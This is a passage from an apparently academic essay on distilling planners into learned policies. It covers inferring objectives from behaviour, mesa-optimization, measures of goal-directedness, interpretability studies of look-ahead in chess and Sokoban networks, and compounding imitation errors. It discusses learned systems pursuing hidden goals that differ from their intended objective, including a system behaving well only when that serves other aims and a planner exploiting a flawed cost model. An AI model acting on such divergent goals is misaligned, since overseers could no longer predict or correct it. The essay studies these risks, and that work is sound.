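They also considered using an objective inferred in one environment in another where actions have different effects. For any true reward function, another can fit the training data equally well while taking any values at all wherever the effects have changed. For example, if the floor was always dry in training, a step forward never ended in a slide, so a reward function can assign any value to sliding without changing any choice until the floor gets wet. The proof relies on rewards that depend on both the state before an action and the state after it. LeCun's cost scores each state separately,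 so the theorem doesn't directly apply to it.

These theorems describe what an outside observer could infer, but they also apply to training. If two networks make the same choices on all the training data, they have the same loss, and only the network's structure and the details of the training process can favour one over the other. The theorems show that the planner's choices alone can't determine which network training will favour, but not which one it will be.

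Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, went further by dropping the assumption that the agent is any good at getting what it wants. They split behaviour into a reward function R and a decision procedure p that turns rewards into a policy, so that p(R) = π. For any policy and any reward function, some procedure produces that policy from that reward function. The proof takes one line, because p can be defined to produce π whatever R is.

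They were writing about inferring human preferences, but three of their decompositions fit a robot that always goes right:

- It has no preferences, and its procedure outputs "right" regardless.
- It gets a reward for going right, and picks the action with the highest reward.
- It gets a penalty for going right, and picks the action with the lowest reward.

The last of these is implausible, but no observation can exclude it. Watching the robot in more buildings doesn't help, because each description covers the whole policy. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest description doesn't help either, because the degenerate descriptions are among the simplest available, while a sensible account of somebody's aims and failings is more complicated. They conclude that an observer has to bring in assumptions that don't come from the behavior itself.

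Engineers who distil a policy are better placed than someone watching a stranger, since they have the weights, the training data and the original objective. But that objective is the planner's, and assigning it to the policy as well would be one of those outside assumptions.

Even when an AI's objective is known, its behaviour in training may not determine what it would choose under new conditions. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) describe a medical AI that chooses between two treatments to maximise a known score and correctly predicts how each affects patients in training. They then ask what it would choose for patients on a second drug that holds blood pressure fixed. They construct two world models that agree on everything seen in training. For the new patients, the treatments score 0.2 and 0.8 under one model and 0.8 and 0.4 under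 the other, so the AI's choice would depend on which model it had. The data can sometimes rule out particular choices, especially when the new condition was common in training. An engineer with access to a planner's world model could also examine it directly, whereas a distilled policy may have no separate world model to examine.

### The corridor after training

Suppose the person stands on the left in 99% of the training cases and on the right in the other 1%. The planner's total penalty is 5 in the common case and 3 in the rare one, an average of 4.98. A policy that always goes right matches the planner 99% of the time. Its total penalty is 5 in the common case and 25 in the rare one, an average of 5.20.

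That is a very good imitation by either measure. A large network with plenty of training might well learn the exception too, but it would probably not be learned if the network were small, the training short or the person hard to see. In a building where people use both corridors equally, the planner's average falls to 4, while the policy's rises to 15, which is worse than tossing a coin at the entrance (14).

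A different test is to change the objective. Suppose people stand where they did in training, but disturbing them no longer adds to the cost. This can happen even with a fixed objective, because LeCun's configurator can change the weight on each term and might set this one to zero during a fire evacuation. The planner immediately switches to the left corridor, at a cost of 3, while the policy still goes right, at a cost of 5. Psychologists use a similar test on animals, changing the value of a food to see whether the animal still works for it.

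The results are easier to interpret alongside a third system, a policy that copied the planner perfectly and always avoids the corridor with the person in it.

| Average cost per trip | Planner | Perfect copy | "Always go right" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training conditions | 4.98 | 4.98 | 5.20 |
| Person equally often on either side | 4 | 4 | 15 |
| Training positions, disturbance costs nothing | 3 | 4.98 | 5 |

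Moving the people makes only the policy that learned the wrong rule fail, while changing the penalty makes both policies fail. The perfect copy made no mistakes in training and would make none in the second building, but it keeps avoiding people after this no longer serves the objective. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also treats changes in where an episode starts and changes in the reward as separate kinds of shift. A policy could pass one test and fail the other, so a good score in new rooms is not evidence that its behaviour would follow a new objective.

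A partial remedy is to include the weights on the cost terms in the policy's input and train it on planner examples that cover many settings of those weights. The network could then learn that the penalty matters, and it would store how the planner's choices vary with the objective over the range covered in training. The same questions would arise outside that range.

### Reflexes and values

People disagree about whether a policy that keeps avoiding humans for no current reason has a value. The disagreement is partly about what "value" means, but the answer also affects what people expect such systems to do.

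Millidge (2022), in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, distinguishes two kinds of optimizer. A direct optimizer, such as a planner, works out an answer to each new situation when it arises. An amortized optimizer, such as a distilled policy, generalizes from the answers it was trained on. Given unlimited computing power, a direct optimizer would find the best solution to the problem, while an amortized one would find the best prediction of what its training data would contain. A direct optimizer aims at its reward function, whereas an amortized one only receives updates from it during training.

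Millidge thinks amortized systems are probably safer than planners in several respects. With enough computing power, a planner can do things that look nothing like its past behaviour. An amortized system is likely to stay close to its past behaviour, and sudden jumps in ability from little data are less likely. If dangerous actions are rare in the training data, extra computing power helps the system reproduce that rarity more accurately. Designers can influence the system through the choice of data as well as the reward. The main danger Millidge sees is misgeneralization, where the network gives too much weight to harmful actions in unfamiliar situations.

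This is an advantage over a planner, which might find a new way to reduce its cost. But the policy that always goes right is perfectly predictable in the second building, where it behaves exactly as it did in training, and it still disturbs someone on half its trips. Repeating past behaviour is safe only while the environment remains similar to the one in training. A distilled policy also learns from a planner, so any harmful shortcut the planner has found is in the training data.

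Shard theory goes further and treats learned dispositions as values. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner developed it as an account of human values. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, says they see values as "contextually activated influences on decision-making", which they call shards. For example, when someone tells a joke and a friend smiles, the brain's reward system strengthens the thoughts that led to the joke. After enough of these occasions, the prospect of the friend's company influences the person's decisions by itself. The Alignment Forum's entry on *shard theory* extends the idea to artificial networks, where a shard is a computation that steers behaviour in certain contexts and becomes more likely to activate again when reinforced.

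On this view, the perfect copy has something like a shard for keeping away from people. The definition doesn't require the shard to match the current objective or the one that originally shaped it. Millidge suggests that shard theory mostly describes amortized agents, and that it implies future AI will look more like them than like planners.

Shard theory is difficult to apply here partly because it concerns reinforcement, whereas many distilled policies learn by imitation. Reinforcement strengthens whatever led to reward, while imitation strengthens whatever made the output agree with the planner, even when the planner was wrong. So a distilled policy could acquire shards that never led to a low cost even in training, if they reproduced the planner's mistakes.

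A more cautious description is that the policy contains reflexes. A thermostat that keeps heating an empty house doesn't value warmth. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, this description decomposes the behaviour into a reward of zero and a procedure that produces the behaviour regardless. It explains everything the corridor policy has done so far without attributing a goal to it.

The two descriptions lead to different predictions when the robot's usual route is blocked. Suppose a cart blocks the entrance to the right-hand corridor, but a side door also leads into it. A robot with only a reflex, such as "always go right", would turn right and bump into the cart. A robot that was steering towards the corridor would try the side door, even if the shorter left corridor were open and empty. Only the second robot has a learned value in the sense used so far, because its behaviour aims at an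 outcome and adapts to reach it. A real policy trained in thousands of buildings could be either, or some mixture, and the choices in its training data wouldn't show which.

### Measuring goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, give a way to put numbers on the question. They start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that we are justified in attributing a goal to a system when doing so helps predict what it does. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), compares a policy with a family of imaginary agents that all pursue some proposed utility function U, with varying degrees of competence. For a single decision, each imaginary agent picks action d in state s with probability

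π_β(d|s) ∝ exp(β · U(d, s))

At β = 0 the agent acts at random, and as β grows it picks the best action more and more reliably. The MEG score is

max over β of the average of [log π_β(d|s) − log(1/n)]

where the average is over the actions the policy really takes, and n is the number of options. It measures how much better the best-fitting agent predicts the policy than random guessing does. With two options the maximum is log 2, or about 0.69. In one of their examples, a mouse that goes towards a piece of cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19 for the goal of getting cheese, and one that always goes towards it scores 0.69.

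The corridor policy is simple enough to score by hand, taking U as the negative of the cost. Its score varies with the conditions, even though its weights and behaviour stay the same. In training conditions, "always go right" scores about 0.63 for the true objective, so it appears strongly directed at keeping trips short and people undisturbed. When people are on each side equally often, it scores less than 0.01. When disturbing people adds nothing to the cost, it scores 0.69, because it takes the worse option every time and the basic measure counts reliable failure as highly as reliable success. MacDermott and colleagues mention an adjustment that makes such scores negative, which would give −0.69.

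They acknowledge that MEG describes how well a goal predicts behaviour under particular conditions, so it can change sharply when conditions do. They suggest that interventions might separate true goals, which still predict behaviour after a change, from spurious ones, which predicted it only before. Comparing the corridor policy's scores across the three conditions is a small version of this test, and the scores count against the true objective as a description of what the policy pursues.

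MEG can also search for the utility function that best fits an agent's behavior. In a small grid world with a cliff, MacDermott and colleagues computed optimal policies as they enlarged the goal area from one square to up to four in each direction. The score for the assigned objective fell because more policies would do well on it by luck. The best-fitting utility function kept scoring high because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, as it would if those were its only goal. An agent that pursues its assigned objective perfectly can therefore give stronger evidence of a narrower goal than of the assigned one.

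For "always go right", the goal of being in the right-hand corridor scores the full 0.69 in all three conditions. This score alone doesn't prove that the policy has a value, because any deterministic policy scores perfectly for the goal of taking the actions it takes. The measure is informative only when the proposed goal is an outcome that the system can reach in several ways, as with the cart and the side door.

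A robot might also fail to reach the corridor because it can't open the side door. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, describe a method by Everitt and colleagues that accounts for ability. It measures what an agent can do, calculates the best performance possible with those abilities, and checks how far the agent falls short of that. For a distilled policy, this would help distinguish lost skill from a changed aim.

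Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) used tests of this sort in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open language model from OpenAI, navigate grids drawn in text. When a locked door blocked the route, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked it up on 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. In another grid with two equally good routes, it picked up a useless key lying on one of them 67% of the time.

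The model was sometimes drawn to the key even when there was no door to open, as it would be if it had learned to value keys. But this model isn't a distilled policy, and the behaviour could have many other causes, including its training on text and the prompt, which explained what keys are for. The pull was also weak, since the model ignored the key on most runs without a door.

Arghal and colleagues think behaviour alone can't settle such questions, partly because a system with other aims might behave well when doing so served those aims. They also trained small networks, called probes, on the model's internal activity and recovered a rough map of the grid and some of the model's next moves. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) describes a more direct test, which copies goal-related internal states from one run of a language model into another and checks whether the output switches to the copied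 sub-goal. A similar experiment on a distilled policy could show whether a stored goal was driving its choices.

Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that any of these methods can measure goals objectively. A mouse that heads for cheese might be after that piece, any cheese, or relief from hunger, and one can always divide the possibilities more finely. They think a score measures only how well a formal model fits a system. The corridor robot raises the same problem, since it might be heading for the right-hand corridor, the longer one or the quieter one. The objection is less damaging for an engineer, who can build a test site where the longest corridor is on the left, the quietest is in the middle, and the one on the right is short and noisy. Each description of the robot's goal predicts a different choice there.

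### Whether the planner is the greater danger

So far the planner has been the standard for judging the policy. Steven Byrnes argued in 2023 that LeCun's planner could itself go badly wrong because of two generalization problems that arise before any distillation.

The intrinsic cost could itself contain learned weights. LeCun wants it to include terms for human joy and pain, but nobody can write a formula for joy. Byrnes guesses that people would label video from the robot, train a network to predict the labels, then freeze the network and install it in the cost module. That network would have to judge scenes unlike any it was trained on. Byrnes gives the example of an AI that straps people to beds and keeps them on a heroin drip while they thank it. The frozen network might score this scene highly for joy, company and praise. Because its weights would be immutable, as LeCun requires, the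 mistake would remain.

The other problem is in the critic, which learns from past states and their costs but has to evaluate untried plans. Byrnes stresses that both problems are adversarial. A planner searches for the lowest cost, so if either network gives some strange situation far too low a cost, the search will tend to find it. Li and colleagues saw a mild version of this with H-JEPA, whose search found plans that looked much better in the world model than they turned out to be.

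In the corridor, the first problem might be a detector that fails to recognise someone sitting on the floor, so the planner sends the robot straight past them. The second might be a critic that gives far too low a cost to a newly opened third corridor. A distilled policy will also make mistakes in unfamiliar places, but it won't search for them, because it only makes a single pass through a network. This supports Millidge's case for amortized systems. The lack of search no longer protects the policy if the planner has already found the error and the policy has learned to copy the result.

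A commenter on Byrnes's post objected that the labels on LeCun's modules could mislead. The commenter wrote that the actor and the critic would probably each develop some planning ability and a specialised world model, and that the actor's values need not match the critic's output. The commenter recommended ignoring the names and looking at how each part is built and trained.

Byrnes replied that the main danger is the system working as designed, with the planner, critic and world model each doing its job and together producing a plan that is terrible for people. He considered more exotic failures, such as a hidden planning agent inside the world model, unlikely in this kind of system and probably preventable. Earlier in the discussion, he had said that separate modules are an advantage because engineers know where the critic is stored and what it does, even if they can't interpret its weights.

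The reader agreed that a bad objective was the first thing to fix, but disagreed that values in the actor were an exotic case. The actor and the critic learn partly from each other, so some mixing of their roles is likely. The corridor example supports the reader because it requires only a policy trained on a limited set of choices, with no hidden agent. Byrnes's order of priorities is reasonable for an agent that plans nearly everything it does. But in an agent that mostly runs in Mode-1, the policy's own dispositions affect every step, while the critic's errors affect actions mainly through old training examples.

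## Whether a network that imitates a planner becomes one

The corridor policy caused trouble without doing any planning of its own. A larger network trained on a planner's choices in thousands of buildings might store a huge number of reactions, each suited to a certain kind of scene. Or it might learn to search for good actions itself, roughly as the planner does. The two possibilities might be impossible to tell apart on the training data.

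The difference matters because a search needs a standard for judging results. LeCun's planner uses the fixed objective, but a search inside the policy would need a standard stored in the policy's own weights. As with the corridor robots, training could not distinguish between standards that all reproduced the planner's choices. Millidge's case for the safety of amortized systems rested partly on their staying close to past behaviour. A policy with its own search might depart from that behaviour, because it could find ways to meet its standard that the planner never demonstrated.

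### Learned optimizers

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, named this possibility mesa-optimization. They call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very well, but it isn't an optimizer, because its designer did the searching. The definition concerns internal structure, so good results alone can't show that a network meets it.

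When training produces a network that is itself an optimizer, there are two objectives:

θ* = argmax_θ E[O_base(π_θ)], where π_θ = argmax_π E[O_mesa(π | θ)]

Training picks the weights θ whose policy π_θ scores best on the base objective, O_base. The policy then chooses the actions that score best on the mesa-objective, O_mesa, which those weights contain and which training never scores directly. A distilled policy is tied even less directly to the fixed objective, because O_base measures only its agreement with the planner.

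Hubinger and colleagues expected learned optimizers mainly where situations vary a lot, and they illustrated this with a simple model. Suppose training can supply P bits of optimization, where each bit halves the remaining options, and there are N kinds of situation that each need a different policy. Building a network that can do x bits of searching for itself uses up f(x) of the training. Each situation then gets

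(P − f(x))/N + x

If P = 10,000 and f(x) = 50x, then with 10 kinds of situation, a network that does no searching gets 1,000 bits for each kind, and one that does 10 bits of searching gets 950 + 10 = 960. With 1,000 kinds, the network that doesn't search gets 10 bits for each, and the one that does gets 9.5 + 10 = 19.5, so searching is better.

They also thought that pressure to keep the network simple would make it more likely to learn to search, since a short procedure can replace a long list of answers. Memory would also make this more likely, by letting a computation continue from one step to the next. A penalty on running time would make it less likely, as would a search procedure that engineers had already built into the system.

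The need to save time and the existence of a planner should both make a distilled policy less likely to develop its own search. But the policy has to act when that planner isn't running, perhaps in a very varied world, which could make search more likely. If a search developed anyway, Hubinger and colleagues would expect the time pressure to favour an objective that is quick to compute over one that matches the intended objective.

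There are good reasons to doubt that a network would develop an internal search. In *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, Millidge argues that a powerful one is hard to build in a fixed number of layers with no loops and no support for branching. A tree search may take thousands of steps, each depending on the one before, but a network with 15 layers can do only 15 steps in sequence, however much it computes in parallel at each. Training also works by small improvements, and a partly formed search procedure may not improve the network's results at all. Millidge is unsure about this, and makes an exception for networks that can pass information to their own later runs, as a language model does when its output becomes part of its next input.

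Hubinger and colleagues guessed that an ordinary network trained to play chess well "plausibly would have to learn to internally perform something like a tree search".

### Chess without search

Five years later, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, measured how much of a chess planner's skill a network could learn. They took 10 million games from the website Lichess and had the planner, Stockfish, score every legal move in about 530 million positions. They trained transformers, the kind of network behind language models, to predict those scores. Their program plays the legal move that the network scores highest.

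The largest network reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess. It solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, and fewer than 2% of the starting positions had appeared in training, so memorization can't explain this result. Stockfish solved 99.8% with the settings used to produce the training scores. In a tournament among programs, the network finished about 410 rating points behind Stockfish, which corresponds to scoring roughly 9% of the points in a match between them.

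Ruoss and colleagues trained a smaller network only to copy Stockfish's best move, as LeCun's recipe would, and it played about 250 points weaker than one trained on the same number of Stockfish's scores.

Strong play doesn't show whether the network searches. The researchers varied the number of layers while keeping the number of weights the same. Puzzle accuracy was 54.7% with 2 layers and lower with 4, then rose to 79.5% with 8 and 81.3% with 16 before falling slightly with 32. A network would need depth to work through a position step by step, but it would also need depth to recognize complicated patterns.

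The failures are more informative. In completely winning positions, the network sometimes switched from one winning plan to another between moves, and could eventually let the game slip to a draw. Ruoss and colleagues had labelled every forced checkmate as a 100% chance of winning, whether it was three moves away or five, so several moves could get the top score. Each move was fine by itself, but the network had no memory of its last move and nothing made it favour a faster win. To address this, the researchers let Stockfish choose whenever the top five moves all scored above 99%.

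When a small version of the network played Fischer random chess, which shuffles the pieces on the back row at the start, its rating dropped from 2054 to 1539. The rules for moving and winning are almost the same, so a program that searches can start from the new position.

Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, tested a network trained to copy Stockfish's chosen moves. On ordinary positions, all its moves were legal and 94% were among Stockfish's ten best. On artificial boards with up to 15 white knights, 90% were legal but only 14% were in the top ten. The top-ten measure is somewhat strict for such boards, since many moves may win, but the network's grasp of the rules clearly carried over better than its strategy.

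They also tested the network on Horde, a variant in which White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing all of White's pieces. The network finished last, behind five weakened versions of a search program built for chess variants. Ordinary Stockfish can't play Horde either, because its search aims at checkmate. Programmers can give a search program the new aim, but the network has no input for one. The result doesn't show how much of the failure came from pursuing the old aim, since a board with 36 pawns is also unlike anything in the network's training.

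### Look-ahead in Leela Chess Zero

To find out whether a network looks ahead, researchers have to examine its internal activity. Most of this work uses Leela Chess Zero (Leela), an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. The version researchers have studied most has 15 layers. It is a distilled policy, because it learned from the results of searches run by an earlier version. It plays at a high level even without search.

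Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, started with 900,000 puzzles and kept the roughly 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker network didn't, reasoning that these were the most likely to need look-ahead. Each has one best line of play, consisting of a move, the opponent's reply, and a follow-up.

Leela has a separate set of internal numbers for each square of the board, which makes it easier to experiment on one square at a time. The researchers altered each position slightly, for example by removing a piece, so that Leela would prefer a different move. They ran both versions through the network and copied the numbers for one square, at one layer, from the altered run into the original. If this spoiled Leela's answer, the replaced numbers had held information that the answer depended on.

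The square where the follow-up move would land was unusually important. Changing it at layer 10 had an average effect equivalent to cutting the probability of the correct first move from 50% to 13%. For the most influential unrelated square, the equivalent drop was only to about 37%. One connection often carried information from the follow-up's square back to the first move's square. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, cutting this connection had an effect at least as large as a drop from 50% to 18%, even though it removed only one of about 1.5 million numbers of its kind.

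Finally, they trained a simple probe to predict the follow-up move from Leela's internal state. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a probe on a network with random weights. Together, the experiments are good evidence that Leela represents a future move and uses it to choose the present one, at least in hard positions. They don't show that Leela compares different lines of play, which a real search would have to do.

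Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, tested the chess network Leela on 609 puzzles with two about equally good lines. Disrupting the follow-up square of one line often made Leela more likely to start the other, as expected if it weighed the two against each other. Cruz also found traces of moves as far as the seventh in a line, counting both players' moves, though the signal was weak by then. Cruz couldn't determine whether this was true planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

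A newer Leela network seems to process its candidate moves in parallel. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) broke the network's activity down into thousands of simpler features and listed the 100 that most affected each of its top two moves. On average, the two lists overlapped by only 7%. This partly answers the doubt about layers, because a network that processes moves in parallel needs fewer steps than a program that processes them one at a time.

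Lin and colleagues also found features that become active when the network rates a position as nearly won or nearly lost. These features are the closest thing in these studies to an internal standard of what is good. They are unsurprising, because Leela is also trained to predict the result of the game. The researchers checked the features against the current position on the board, so it's unclear whether the network also uses them to score future positions it predicts.

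### When look-ahead finds the move and the network plays another

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found that Leela's look-ahead doesn't always decide its move. They worked out which move the network would have played if it had stopped at each layer. In thousands of puzzles, which they call forgotten puzzles, the correct move ranked first at some middle layer but not in the final output. Of those they studied closely, about 87% involved a sacrifice, and Leela usually replaced the winning move with a quiet one.

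When Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier experiments on these puzzles, they found that the look-ahead worked much as usual, but the late layers increasingly favoured safe moves over aggressive ones. They then altered the activity near the end of the network so that it gave less weight to reducing the opponent's threats, and Leela solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of puzzles, the same change raised its success rate from 88.6% to 92.4%, though it also made some correct answers wrong.

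To check whether the planner caused the forgetting, the researchers also ran the kind of search that produces Leela's training targets. It favoured the correct move in 99.4% of the forgotten puzzles. If these positions had come up in training, Leela would have learned from the right answer, but they probably never did. Caution usually works in ordinary games, and Leela applied it to positions where it doesn't.

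This is a real case of a distilled policy departing from its planner while keeping its ability to look ahead. Leela's caution persists where it no longer helps, which could mean that it has learned to value safety, but a general lean towards quiet moves would explain the results equally well. The experiments did not test whether Leela would find unusual ways of making itself safe, as the robot did when it tried the side door.

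### Planning in Sokoban

Some of the clearest evidence of planning inside a network comes from networks trained to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The networks learned by trial and error from rewards, with no planner to imitate, so they are evidence of what a network can learn but not of what distillation tends to produce. They are also recurrent, meaning they carry information from one step to the next, and Hubinger and colleagues had listed this kind of memory among the conditions that favour internal search.

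According to *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), one such network solved 4.7% more puzzles when it saw the opening position ten times before its first move. The extra time would not obviously help a network that had only a fixed set of reactions. Parts of the network's memory directly represent the directions it is likely to move, both soon and later.

*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) describes how the plans develop. The network represents future box movements on a kind of internal map and revises them over several steps, and changing these representations changes what it does. Extra time helps because it prevents greedy moves before the plan has settled. The network also gains time by pacing about at the start of a puzzle. The researchers leave open what goal such a network has and hope others will use this one to find out.

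### World models that can be recovered from behaviour

These studies all looked inside particular networks. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that any agent good enough at a wide range of goals contains a world model, whatever its design or training.

Their agent receives a goal along with its observations. A goal can be a chain of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between such chains. The agent must succeed with at least (1 − δ) times the probability of the best possible agent, so δ measures its shortfall. The environment has a finite number of states, all visible to the agent and all reachable from one another, and its rules don't change. Under these conditions, someone who can only ask the agent what it would do can estimate the probability P of any result of any action, with an error of at most

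√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For an event with a 50% chance and an agent with a shortfall of 0.1, the error is at most about 0.11 when n is 51 and 0.03 when n is 501.

The method is to offer the agent a choice of goals and see which it pursues. For example, a robot facing a door that sometimes sticks might bet either that the door will open at most 20 times in 50 tries or that it will open more often. Its first action commits it to one bet. By varying the threshold of 20 and noting where the robot switches bets, an observer can estimate how often the door opens. A robot that chose well across many such bets would need to have this information somewhere in its policy.

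Richens and colleagues also tested a version of the method on agents in a small artificial world with 20 states. It recovered the world's rules with a low average error, even though the agents failed completely at some goals. They also proved that the policy of an agent that cares only about the next state need not contain any information about the world's rules, so the theorem depends on goals that take several steps.

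The proof by Richens and colleagues applies to a distilled policy only if the policy accepts many different goals, perhaps from LeCun's configurator. Even then, they stress that it shows the policy contains a world model, not that the policy plans with it. The proof shows even less about the policy's objectives, because the observer chooses the goals and the proof assumes that the agent pursues them competently. That assumption is in doubt for a distilled policy, which might be pursuing something else.

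### Prediction without a known objective

Nearly all the evidence from chess and Sokoban is about prediction. This evidence makes it hard to maintain that these networks are only tables of reactions, and it shows that 15 layers are enough for some look-ahead. But networks with different goals could predict equally well, just as a goalkeeper who has taken a bribe can predict where the ball will go as well as an honest one can. Studying how a network predicts is therefore not enough to learn which goal its predictions serve.

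Evidence of an internal objective would require a different experiment, in which researchers find the part of a network that scores predicted results, change what it scores highly, and see whether the network then works out new ways to reach the new goal. Sandmann and colleagues came closest when they turned down Leela's caution and its choices changed as expected. However, their measure of caution covered only one move ahead, and they didn't establish how the network represents safety or whether it uses safety to score whole lines of play.

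The same gap would remain if an engineer looked inside a distilled corridor policy and found an accurate prediction of where people were about to walk. A policy would need that prediction whether it avoided disturbing people, avoided being held up by them, or had learned to seek them out.

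## Errors that grow when the policy acts alone

Small copying errors can lead a distilled policy far from anything the planner would have done, even if the policy has no goal of its own. The planner's examples cover the states the planner reached. When the policy acts alone, a slightly wrong action leads to a slightly different state, which those examples may not cover.

In *An Invitation to Imitation*, Bagnell (2015) uses a driving game to explain the problem. A simple linear controller learns to steer from recordings of a person's driving, in which the car is nearly always in the middle of the road. Sooner or later the controller steers a little differently from the person, and the car drifts towards the edge. Hardly any of the recordings show the car there, so the controller's next decision is likely to be worse, and soon the car is off the road. The usual check, testing the controller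 on recordings left out of training, did not reveal the problem, because the controller predicted the person's steering almost as well on those recordings as on the training data.

### How fast the cost can grow

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) gives a short proof of an upper bound on the damage these errors can do. Suppose a task lasts T steps and each step has a loss between 0 and 1. Let εₜ be the probability that the policy's action differs from the planner's at step t, measured in the states the planner visits, and let ε be the average of εₜ over the task.

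1. Until its first mistake, the policy follows the path the planner would have taken. The probability that the first mistake comes at step t is therefore at most εₜ.
2. After a mistake, the policy may be in states that its training never covered. In the worst case it pays the full cost of 1 at every remaining step, and at most T steps remain.
3. The expected extra cost is therefore at most T × (ε₁ + … + ε_T). The sum in brackets equals Tε, so the bound is T²ε.

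With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, the bound is 10,000 × 0.001 = 10, out of a possible 100. At most one run in ten contains a mistake, but every step after the mistake may also go wrong. If mistakes are equally likely at every step, the average one comes halfway through the run, so the worst case is nearer 5. Either way, doubling the length of the task can quadruple the total error.

For some tasks the extra cost does grow with the square of T, so the bound can't be improved in general. Bagnell suggests reading T as the time over which one mistake can keep having effects, which may be much shorter than the task. A robot that clips a door frame and straightens up loses a second or two, but if it drops the pan, it fails the rest of the task.

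### Training on the policy's own mistakes

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) introduced DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), an algorithm that removes one factor of T in many tasks by changing which states the policy trains on. Anthony and colleagues later used DAgger to strengthen their Hex apprentice.

1. Run the planner, record each state with the action chosen there, and train a first policy.
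2. Let the policy act, and record the states it reaches.
3. Run the planner on each of those states to find the action it would have chosen. These actions go into the data as labels, but nobody carries them out.
4. Train a new policy on all the examples collected so far, and return to step 2. At the end, keep the policy that performs best in validation.

After a few rounds, the driving data include the edge of the road and the steering that leads back from it.

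The new bound is uTε, where ε is the error rate in the states the policy visits, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the planner takes over immediately afterwards. The derivation starts with the planner in control of all T steps, then switches them to the policy one at a time, from the beginning. Switching step t adds at most u, and only when the policy and planner choose different actions, so it adds at most uεₜ on average, where εₜ is the policy's error rate at that step. The average of εₜ over all steps is ε, so the T switches together add at most uTε.

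If u is 1, the bound in the example falls from 10 to 100 × 0.001 = 0.1. But if the planner can't undo a mistake either, u can be as large as T, and the bound goes back to 10. The comparison also somewhat overstates DAgger's advantage, because an error rate of 0.001 is harder to reach on all the states the policy's mistakes lead to than on the states the planner visits.

In the racing game Super Tux Kart, a linear controller that copied a human driver fell off the track three or four times a lap, and more laps of data didn't help, because the laps all looked alike. After 15 rounds of DAgger, the controller never fell off.

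Ross and colleagues' other game is closer to distillation, because the expert was a planner. It played Super Mario Bros. with full access to the game's internal state and could simulate the exact result of any action. The copy often got stuck against obstacles because the planner always jumped from some way back, so no example showed what to do right next to one. DAgger supplied those examples, and Mario then travelled about 3,000 units per stage, out of roughly 4,250. The best version let the planner make some of the moves in early rounds. This probably helped because Mario otherwise spent those rounds collecting thousands of nearly identical views of the same wall.

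A planner suits DAgger better than a human teacher does. A person has to spend hours giving the right steering for a car that isn't responding to them, whereas a planner can label any state using some computing time. LeCun's recipe for turning Mode-2 into Mode-1 could be carried out with or without this advantage. If the agent trains its policy only on plans made while the planner was choosing the actions, the policy learns only from states the planner reached. If the agent also makes plans from states that Mode-1 reached, and trains on those too, the recipe becomes a form of DAgger.

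DAgger still can't label states that never came up in training. If the kitchen robot trained only on dry floors, it never slid, so the planner never had a slide to correct. On the first wet floor after deployment, the policy faces a state it hasn't learned to handle, like the copied Mario next to an unfamiliar wall. The labels can also be wrong, since a planner with a learned world model may predict badly in the unusual states that a clumsy policy reaches.

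Some failures come from limits on what the policy can perceive. Bagnell describes a small aircraft that learned by DAgger to fly between forest trees almost as well as its human pilot. It typically crashed when it dodged a tree, lost sight of it, and hit it sideways while avoiding the next one. The correct label then depends on a tree that is no longer in view, so the policy needed memory more than labels.

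### Better and worse than the square

Later theory has moved the estimate in both directions. The T²ε bound takes the error rate as given. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, asked how much extra cost remains after a policy has trained on n recorded runs, and found that plain copying deserves a better reputation. They assumed that one network handles every step, that the expert is deterministic, and that training uses the log loss, −log π(a|s), as the simpler Hex apprentice did. The extra cost is then at most proportional to

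T log|Π| / n

where |Π| is the number of different policies the network could represent. The older analysis had T² in place of T. A task twice as long therefore needs twice as many recordings, where the older analysis called for four times as many. The gain comes from the log loss, which adds up over a run, so that training controls how well the network predicts whole runs as well as single actions. Under these assumptions, DAgger has no general advantage.

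Foster and colleagues tested the prediction on a simulated walking robot, with runs of 50 to 500 steps, and on an Atari game. After they adjusted the scores for length, the copies did no worse on long runs than on short ones.

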